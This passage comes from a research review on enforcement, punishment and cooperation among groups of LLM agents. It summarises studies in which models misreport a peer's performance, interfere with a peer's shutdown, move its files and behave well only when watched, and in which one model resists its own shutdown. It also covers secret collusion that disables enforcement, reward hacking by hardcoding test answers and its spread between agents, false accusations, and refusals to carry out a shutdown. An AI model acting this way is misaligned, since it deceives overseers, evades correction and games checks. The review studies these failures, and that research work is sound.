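Incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Removing even a restrained fisher leaves more fish for the others, and a fisher loses nothing by filing a report, so a defector intent on maximizing its catch would report everyone. Better information may also have helped, since every fisher sees all the catches, while a marketer sees only a few popular posts and a chatbot sees only its last opponent's answer.

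Good information alone did not prevent false reports. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt saw the same catches but filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, and their reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds. In the other two games, that prompt raised false reporting only modestly. Prompted agents came close to the fine-tuned agents' rate of false reporting only when the prompt hinted at misusing the enforcement system.

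### Five rules for acting on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five enforcement rules, starting with the initial one, which they call Naive.

Under Checked, a very small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) first reads the accused agent's recent public actions and the accuser's stated reason. The platform removes the accused only if this verifier finds a clear violation. An accuser whose report is rejected faces no penalty and can try again in the next round.

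Backfire removes the accuser if the verifier rejects its report. This stops serial accusers quickly, but it also removes agents that make an honest mistake. The verifier can also err. If it wrongly rejects one in ten correct reports, an honest agent that files one correct report every round has a 21% chance of surviving all 15 rounds.

RepVote instead gives every agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

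where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. When an agent files a report, the platform adds the agent's reliability to a suspicion total for the accused. The verifier examines the case only when that total reaches 2/3. The platform then resets the total and updates the score of every agent that contributed to it. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record needs support from others.

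RepVote is vulnerable because an agent can offset its false reports with true ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, it can keep its reliability above the starting level indefinitely.

EscRepVote closes this loophole by making each rejected report count for more than the one before:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Under EscRepVote, an agent's first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator of its score, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. To get back to its starting score of 2/3, the agent needs a total of 6 upheld reports after one rejection, 18 after two and 36 after three. Out of 300 reports, it could therefore file only 9 false ones without falling below its starting score, compared with 100 under RepVote.

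### An honest mistake and a serial accuser

Suppose that an honest agent reports real offenders but makes a mistake in round 3, while a false accuser reports the same innocent member every round. Nobody else files reports, and the verifier is always right. Assume also that suspicion carries over from one round to the next, and that each check adds one upheld or rejected report to the reporter's record. Under EscRepVote, the two agents' scores develop like this:

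| Round | Honest agent's report | Honest agent's reliability afterwards | False accuser's report | False accuser's reliability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upheld | 0.75 | Rejected | 0.33 |
| 2 | Upheld | 0.80 | Too weak to trigger a check | 0.33 |
| 3 | Rejected (honest mistake) | 0.50 | Rejected | 0.17 |
| 4 | Too weak to trigger a check | 0.50 | Too weak | 0.17 |
| 5 | Repeated and upheld | 0.56 | Too weak | 0.17 |
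| 6 | Too weak (new offender) | 0.56 | Too weak | 0.17 |
| 7 | Repeated and upheld | 0.60 | Rejected | 0.10 |

The honest agent's mistake causes delays. Until it regains its starting score in round 11, it has to report each offender twice unless another member reports the same offender. The false accuser needs seven more reports to trigger its next check, in round 14. Backfire would have removed the accuser in round 1, but also the honest agent in round 3. Naive would have removed the innocent member immediately.

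Over 15 rounds, the false accuser gets four reports checked under EscRepVote and 15 under Checked. Real verifiers make mistakes, so more checks put the innocent member at greater risk. If the verifier wrongly upholds one false report in ten, the innocent member's chance of removal is 34% with four checks and 79% with 15.

Several accusers acting together would do better than one, because their scores add up. Eight new agents that all report the same member could trigger a check in each of the first four rounds. Ye and Steinhardt note that their mathematical analysis of the scores does not cover coordinated attacks. EscRepVote also never removes an agent for false reporting, only for breaking a norm, and only if somebody successfully reports it.

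### How well the rules worked

The researchers tested every rule in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent (one fine-tuned and three prompted). They measured the share of offenders each rule removed and the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake, then combined the two into one score. Random removal scores 1. A score of 2 means the rule removes offenders at twice the rate of compliant agents, if removals of both kinds rise in proportion.

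| Rule | Marketing, fine-tuned bad agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned bad agents | Fishery, fine-tuned bad agents | Worst score in any setting | Settings where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

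No rule was best in every setting. Backfire did extremely well when the prompt encouraged false reports, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot game with the most explicit prompt, because nearly every false report gave it grounds to remove a bad agent. But it did worse than random with fine-tuned chatbots. With the win-at-all-costs prompt in the marketing game, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of offenders, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

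EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of defector to expect. It also used less computation for verification than Checked in eight settings. In the comparison that Ye and Steinhardt highlight, their best rule removed the same share of offenders as Naive but only half the share of compliant agents.

That is a real improvement, but it still leaves many innocent victims. If removals rose in proportion, a rule with EscRepVote's score of 2.39 in the chatbot game would remove about 38% of compliant agents by the time it had removed 90% of offenders. The score also doesn't show how many offenders a rule removes, and EscRepVote was slower than some of the other rules.

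Small differences between the rules may be noise. The same version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the fine-tuned marketing game in the main results, which used eight runs per setting, and 3.40 in a separate test that used four.

### Does the institution matter more than the model?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a spotlight position paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that agents that are each well aligned can still do harm as a group. It therefore says researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it operates under. The possible failures it lists include punishment cascades, in which one punishment sets off others, and failures of repair, in which a group cannot restore cooperation after a breach. It calls for sanctions that members can understand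 and accept as legitimate, that fit the offence, and that the group can reverse, rather than for more punishment.

Ye and Steinhardt's results support judging models and rules together. In the marketing game, changing the rule from Naive to EscRepVote while keeping the same kind of bad agents doubled the score. In the chatbot game, changing the bad agents while keeping the Backfire rule raised the score from 0.72 to 6.83. A test of the model alone or the rule alone would have missed both effects. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) applies this idea by keeping the agents and their task fixed and changing only the rule about who bears the consequences.

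The claim that well-aligned agents can do harm together is harder to assess from this study, because half of the agents in every game were bad. Good agents did make mistaken reports, and under Naive or Backfire these could remove compliant agents without any bad agent's help. But the study doesn't show how a group of only good agents would fare.

It also provides little evidence about punishment cascades. The closest case was the fishery in which aggressive agents eliminated most of the group within three rounds. But those agents made their reports because of their prompt, and agents could not retaliate against their accusers because they never learned who had reported them. Revealing the accuser's name would let an innocent agent defend itself, but it might start the kind of feud that the position paper describes.

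The clearest gap is that a wrongly convicted agent has no way back, because all five rules remove agents permanently. Even a majority vote that returns a plunderer's catch is easier to undo. Ye and Steinhardt suggest limiting how often an offender can act, or suspending it temporarily, although they note that milder penalties would also deter less. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, starts with warnings and moves through limits and suspensions to bans. If an agent malfunctions, the platform instead reduces its voting weight and puts its work in a low-priority queue. The fault does not count as a step towards a ban, so the agent can return to full participation once its operator has repaired it.

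Researchers have only begun to compare such institutions. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes doing so by giving different institutions to matched populations of agents. Its seven design principles include opportunities for criticism and correction. Better institutions may not be enough, however. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts cannot cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what would be best for the group. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it. If so, an operator has to choose models that care about the group, as well as good rules.

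### Who judges the accusations?

Every rule in the study except Naive relies on a verifier that both sides accept and that can see what the accused did. A weak verifier leaves the group exposed to false reports. In the fishery with the most explicit prompt, Checked scored 0.92, the same as Naive and slightly worse than random, so the verifier evidently filtered out few of them.

An accuser could also use its stated reason, which the verifier reads, to persuade the verifier to uphold a false report. If this works, the group loses an innocent member and the accuser's reliability goes up. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to fool the verifier. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that the less credible a verifier is, the more decisions depend on sentiment, and the more an agent can gain by manipulating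 opinion.

On a shared platform, the owner might supply the verifier. A group without an owner could try to judge accusations itself, but language model agents have done badly at this. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put five honest agents and two hidden saboteurs in a simulated building, where the honest agents had to complete tasks and vote out the saboteurs. An honest agent voting at random among the other six would pick a saboteur 33% of the time. Six open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters did so 29.9% of the time on average, so about seven in ten of their votes accused an innocent agent. Larger models were not reliably better. The agents could not discuss what they had seen, so the honest agents could not pool evidence, but the saboteurs also had no chance to mislead them in discussion.

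Members can instead pool ratings of one another. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the weight of each rating and lets old ratings fade. A single rating of the lowest possible value reduces a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to about 0.46. In simulations, slanderers that gave every peer the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's games were bad, so pooled ratings would probably have failed there if all of those agents had slandered their peers.

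Gossip can also work without a judge if agents compare it with their own experience. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents took turns deciding whether to give up something of their own to help a stranger, who then told everyone how the agent had behaved. With most of the models tested, honest agents still earned more on average than two colluders who refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism. An individual victim of the slander could still have fared badly, and Zhu and colleagues warn that such systems could lead to unfair ostracism. Withholding help is at least a milder penalty than removal, and agents can resume helping if they learn that the gossip was false.

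Another approach, called peer prediction, rewards each reporter according to how its report compares with other members' reports on the same target. It can make honesty the best policy for each reporter when the others are honest. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out that peer prediction needs several reports on the same target, and that members may settle on a coordinated answer that carries no information. For example, they could all call everyone innocent or all condemn the same victim. Copies of a single model might converge on such an answer without communicating.

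## Do agents protect, copy or ignore a misbehaving peer?

A group that has correctly identified an offender still needs members willing to act against it. In the six-member raid example, four of the five potential victims had to commit to the defence before the raid stopped being worthwhile for the raider. If one of the five sides with the raider, the other four must all commit. If two side with the raider, the remaining three are too few to make the raid not worthwhile. Members that ignore the raid weaken the defence just as much. A member that copies the raider is worse, because the group loses a defender and gains a second raider.

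### Protecting a peer from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would do its job faithfully when that would lead to another model's shutdown. The eight models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. In each scenario, set in a fictional company, the model either graded a peer's work or managed the server that held the peer's files. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. It knew the peer only through a record of their past work together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

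The researchers counted how often a model misreported the peer's performance, interfered with the shutdown, moved the peer's files to safety, or behaved properly only when it thought it was being watched. All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways. The rate reached 99% for cooperative peers and was lower, though not zero, for uncooperative ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal does less harm to a group than a false report, because the others know the offender is still there.

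*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, also found that protection increased with trust in the peer. The exact rates are less dependable, since those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model between the two studies.

### Harm, role-play or solidarity?

Nobody knows why the models do this. According to Kahn, the researchers' possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that gave models too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve their peers.

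The replication provides some evidence against solidarity among AI systems as the reason models protect a peer. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and kept everything else the same. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This result and Claude Haiku 4.5's objections both fit a broad aversion to harm.

But aversion to harm doesn't easily explain why trust makes such a difference, since a shutdown is just as final for an uncooperative peer. Loyalty to past partners of any kind would explain it better. So might role-play, because a story about a trusted colleague facing dismissal can lead the model to play the loyal friend. Kimi K2.5 nearly always wrote in its reasoning that protecting the peer conflicted with its instructions, and then gave a justification. This rules out simple misunderstanding in most of those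 cases, but a model playing a role could write the same thing.

The peers in these scenarios had done poor work or been difficult partners, but they had not robbed or attacked anyone, and the penalty was permanent. The results are therefore mainly evidence of agents' reluctance to impose an extreme penalty for a minor failing, and that reluctance is not obviously a fault. Rehm's fishing agents were similarly unwilling to exile a named member that had done nothing wrong. Agents might be much more willing to impose a fine or require the return of a stolen catch.

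The effect of trust is more worrying for collective security, because a patient defector can earn trust by behaving well until it defects, as the most successful deviators in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments did. If agents protect partners that have treated them well, this defector's closest partners would be its strongest defenders. An operator could reduce the problem by having agents that have never worked with the accused judge and punish it.

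The presence of a peer may also make a misbehaving agent harder to remove. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it did not.

### Secret alliances

An agent may also side with a peer to gain an advantage. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games a tool to share with one other player, either a private channel between them or strategic hints for both. They told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

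Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that included language about unfairness, but both accepted some offers when that language was removed. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The neutral wording is the more realistic test, because a real conspirator has no reason to call its own proposal unfair. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time.

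Four small open models then played the games with the tools. In one game, Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and says what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge runs a higher risk of elimination, so challenging is a simple form of enforcement that puts the challenger at risk. Once a secret tool gave two players a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7% and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 74% of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

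In the other game, Cleanup, players gather apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. Their only way to punish a neighbour is to freeze them for five steps. After an alliance formed, the two outsiders almost stopped cleaning and freezing, so the group lost its river upkeep and its means of punishment. The outsiders' scores barely rose from then on.

This is fairly direct evidence that a private pact can disable a group's enforcement, although only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played the full games. Agents that refuse such a pact can limit the damage. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. A refusal would protect the others better if the agent also told them about the proposal.

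### How cheating spreads

Agents may also copy a misbehaving peer without trying to protect it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the predictions and analysis. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricks such as writing the expected answer into the code, and required an agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code.

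Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. What they saw of their teammates changed this dramatically. The figures below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna, but they come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94–96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
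| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated. The agents apparently treated anything the checking system accepted as permitted, despite a written rule to the contrary.

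Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Overall, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

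Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. Agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Restarting agents that have seen an offence may therefore do more to prevent cheating than punishing them.

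### Why a punished example may not deter

Groups usually hope that punishing one offender will discourage the others. Vaid's experiment comes close to testing this with an audit note about a teammate who had cheated and suffered for it. The note reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. But in the experiments where agents saw no cheater, at most about 44% of copies of the same model cheated. Showing the group a punished cheater probably caused more cheating than showing it no cheater.

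A likely reason is that the record contained the cheater's code. Agents that could not pass the faulty test honestly could now see a method that worked, and it still worked after the reviewer or the auditor had condemned it. Public punishment shows other agents the offence as well as the penalty, so it deters them only if the penalty influences them more.

The agents in this experiment had no way to weigh an expected loss against the gain from cheating. The note did not say what the cheater had lost or whether the next cheater would lose it too, and the agents had no earnings at stake. Honest code failed the test anyway, so an agent had little to lose by cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents ignore penalties in general.

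The result also applies better to some offences than to others. Everyone in a public goods game already knows how to withhold a contribution, so punishing a free rider reveals nothing new. The danger is greater when the offender has discovered something, such as a new way to exploit a shared platform. The group could then announce the penalty and the harm done but keep the method out of the shared record. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. But if members vote on guilt, they may have to see the evidence, including the method.

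Early warnings seem more promising. In teams of agents that saw an unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 cheated when there was no warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. Warnings had little effect once the system had accepted the cheat. A group that wants to stop cheating from spreading therefore has a strong reason to object before the cheater gets its reward.

### Which agents resist, and which report?

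Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) compared seven models on similar tasks. In each team, three agents of the same model worked alongside a scripted fourth, which said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing. Across 420 teams, 66.2% of agents cheated when the scripted agent said it had cheated, 62.9% when it said nothing and 55.7% when it said it had reported the test.

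The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the scripted agent had posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much easier to influence. It cheated 78.3% of the time beside a silent peer, 98.3% beside a cheating one and 45.0% beside an honest one. Honesty can therefore spread as well as cheating, although the honest announcement did not reduce cheating in 60 further teams of mixed models.

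The excuse for cheating spread along with the cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the confession, compared with 3.4% after silence. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning to write the expected answer into the program. If one member can change the rule this easily, later members may not recognise cheating as an offence.

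Agents differed just as much in whether they told anyone about the peer's cheating. The two Claude models mentioned it in about 90% of their final reports to the user. The other five models did so in only about 6%, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work without reading the peer's message. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat made no clear difference to reporting (31.0% against 29.0%). Agents almost never confronted the peer in the chat, partly because they had been instructed not to discuss their tasks.

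Reporting helps a group identify an offender, and hotlines for AI agents depend on it. It is much less demanding than punishing, because the reporter gives up nothing and leaves the penalty to somebody else. Two older Claude models sometimes refused outright to shut down a peer. The members of a group could be excellent at reporting an offender and still all be unwilling to punish the offender themselves.

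### When enforcement is nobody's job

Social psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of Claude models for this tendency. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

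A single agent tended to choose safety, but a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often did not. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. A model can evidently fail badly on one task and pass on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

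Each programmer in a team was responsible for one part of the program. The teams ran the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in safety on the sepsis task, but explained the results of the news task less well.

If a team checks the finished program less often than a single agent does, each member has become much less likely to check than the team's overall rate suggests, because any one member can raise the alarm. Suppose that an agent working alone would check nine times in ten. If nine agents decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks falls below 90% only if each agent's own chance drops below about 23%.

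Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone. This restored safety to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and to within a few points of it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. The specification alone did not make agents check more often, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

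The failure of shared responsibility counts against arrangements like Article 16 of the League Covenant, which gave every member the same duty to act. The cause differs from second-order free riding, however, because these agents gained nothing by leaving the problem alone and mostly treated it as outside their assignment. Appointing one agent to punish defectors might therefore help such a group much more than rewarding agents that punish.

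No member of these teams was misbehaving. A safety lead that readily fixes a colleague's code might still hesitate to punish the colleague, because punishment, unlike a repair, hurts someone. The position is also attractive to a defector, since authority over everyone's work resembles the power of the "king" that emptied the pool in Borah's experiments. In a separate consulting task, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethical score of Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent. That independence would also help if the manager were the offender.

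### Does the size of the group matter?

Most experiments on punishment use between three and ten agents, while real platforms may have thousands. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested how group size affects a much simpler choice. Agents met in random pairs and each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To study large populations with less computation, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents' choices.

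Groups often developed a preference that their members did not have individually, and the preference was stronger in larger groups. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and every time with a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to roughly ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. For one pair, Llama agents favoured one word individually but the other in groups of six or more.

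These results can't predict whether a large group would punish a defector, because choosing a word harms nobody and the game rewards agents simply for agreeing. They do suggest a danger, since joint punishment also depends on members matching one another's choices. If the same dynamics applied, a slight tendency towards inaction that is barely visible among three agents could make inaction certain among a thousand. A slight tendency to punish could grow in the same way.

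Group size does not always matter. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups of five had only slightly higher final scores than groups of three on a reasoning task (0.798 versus 0.789). In Vaid's experiments, almost no agents cheated in teams of either 7 or 256 when the record was empty, so team size alone did not cause the cheating.

Discussion may also change what a group will accept. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models deliberating in pairs or threes were more willing than single models to approve of harming one person to benefit many. The dilemmas were about people, not AI agents, but a similar shift could make a group more willing to punish an offender, or to sacrifice an innocent member when that seemed useful. Operators should therefore test agents in groups of the size they plan to deploy, and let the agents talk during testing if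 they will be able to talk once deployed.

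## Can contracts, mediators or deposits do the work of punishment?

A group could avoid relying on its members to punish offenders by fixing the consequences of an offence in advance. If a program deducts a fine automatically, the fine applies even when some members would protect the offender and others would leave the punishment to someone else. But the members must first agree to the arrangement, and it must still work when one of them intends to exploit the rest.

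### Four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of changing a game so that selfish players have reason to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini twice because it played both with and without reasoning. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. In all four, self-interest leads to a worse result for everyone than cooperation would. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the lower player earns its own number plus 2, and the higher player earns the lower number minus 2, so each has reason to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust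 more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to keep 1 unit or contribute it, and contributions are multiplied by 1.5.

When agents played a game only once, with no mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, and even it withheld its contribution in about 80% of public goods games. These agents look much more selfish than the steady givers in the collective-risk game, but they were given a selfish goal and a neutral description of the game. Under similar conditions, Claude and Gemini also stopped giving in the collective-risk game when there was no risk.

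The four mechanisms work as follows:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a defector risks losing its partners' cooperation.
- Reputation: players get new partners each round, who can see their record. In one version the record covers only the player's own recent games. In the other it also covers its past partners' games, those partners' partners' games, and so on.
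- Mediation: each agent proposes a mediator, a rule that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, depending on how many do. The agents vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner or play for itself.
- Contract: each agent proposes payments attached to the possible moves, such as a fine for withholding. The agents vote, and each decides whether to sign the winning contract. If all of them sign, the software carries out the payments.

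Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a stable outcome, where no player gains by changing only its own move, and another outcome that every player prefers. Each mechanism then lets players reach the better outcome's payoffs through a plan that no player would gain by abandoning at any point. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller kind of record.

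The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will find this plan. Universal defection remains stable under every mechanism, because a player that expects the others to reject the contract and defect has no better option than to defect too. The raid example had the same problem.

### What the agents achieved

The scores below are averages across all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff in the public goods game, where each player earns 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone contributes.

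| Mechanism | Score with an equal mix of models | Score after selection by payoff | Public goods payoff, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.02 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.17 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.321 | not calculated | 1.09 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated | 1.05 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.44 |

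Contracts and mediation worked best, although their margins of error overlap. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed each round. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Yet they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

The selection column shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with one another, and cooperation becomes almost complete. These results are calculated from the payoffs already measured, so they assume that no new model that is better at exploiting the others enters the population.

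The public goods game is the most relevant to collective security because it has more than two players. Relative to the benefit of cooperation, the temptation to defect is as large as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the two games are roughly comparable. On a scale from 0 to 1, repetition scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 0.33 in the public goods game. Mediation fell from 0.83 to 0.47, while contracts went from 0.84 to 0.88. Contracts probably avoided this drop because they can fine the defector alone, whereas players under repetition can only withhold their contributions from everyone.

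In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, Tewolde suggests that contracts also do well because they are easy to understand. An agent can read the new payoffs directly, but it has to interpret a record of past games. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of the mechanisms. For example, a reputation system with an agreed standard of good conduct might do better.

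The account also describes a later experiment in which agents received a score for how similar their partner was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. A defector could therefore exploit such a system by faking its score. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the paper on this experiment, adds that similarity rarely produced cooperation in games with more than two players.

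### A fine agreed in advance

In CoopEval's public goods game, all three players get 1.5 if they all contribute. If one withholds, it gets 2 and the other two get 1 each. Now suppose that all three have signed a contract under which a defector pays 0.6, shared equally by the others. The table compares this with a mediator that contributes for its members only if all three delegate:

| Arrangement | Lone defector gets | Each of the others gets |
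|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Contract with a fine of 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Mediator | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under both arrangements, a defector ends up with less than the 1.5 it would get by cooperating. Withholding gains a player 0.5 whatever the others do, so any fine above 0.5 makes contributing more profitable. In this game, 94% of the contracts the agents proposed made contributing at least as profitable as withholding, regardless of what the others did.

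The mediator works only if it contributes for no one when a member stays out. If it still contributed for the two members that delegated, the third could stay out and collect 2. The two willing members therefore lose the benefit of cooperation under the mediator, whereas the contract leaves them with 1.3 each.

The contract also removes the second-order free-rider problem, because nobody gives up anything to impose the fine and the other two members receive 0.3 each. A majority vote to return a plunderer's catch to the lake has a similar advantage. But sharing out the fine gives members a reason to make false accusations if the enforcer relies on their reports.

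A badly chosen contract can also make a member worse off. With contracts in place, Qwen averaged 1.78 in the public goods game, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Claude's figure has a very wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous when contracts were available. An exploiter might therefore gain more by proposing a lopsided contract than by breaking a fair one.

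Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared forms of contract in a game where two players cross a board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Each player has chips of only one main colour, so they often need each other's help. Without contracts, the six models broke 32% of their promises to use their chips for a partner's move, sometimes because they had run out. When both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that a program enforced, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted move by move. The agents apparently relied too heavily on these looser contracts and made too few of the additional trades they needed.

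On boards where only one player needed help, enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. A strong member may therefore see little reason to sign, although these agents accepted 86% of contracts across all boards.

### Binding the defenders

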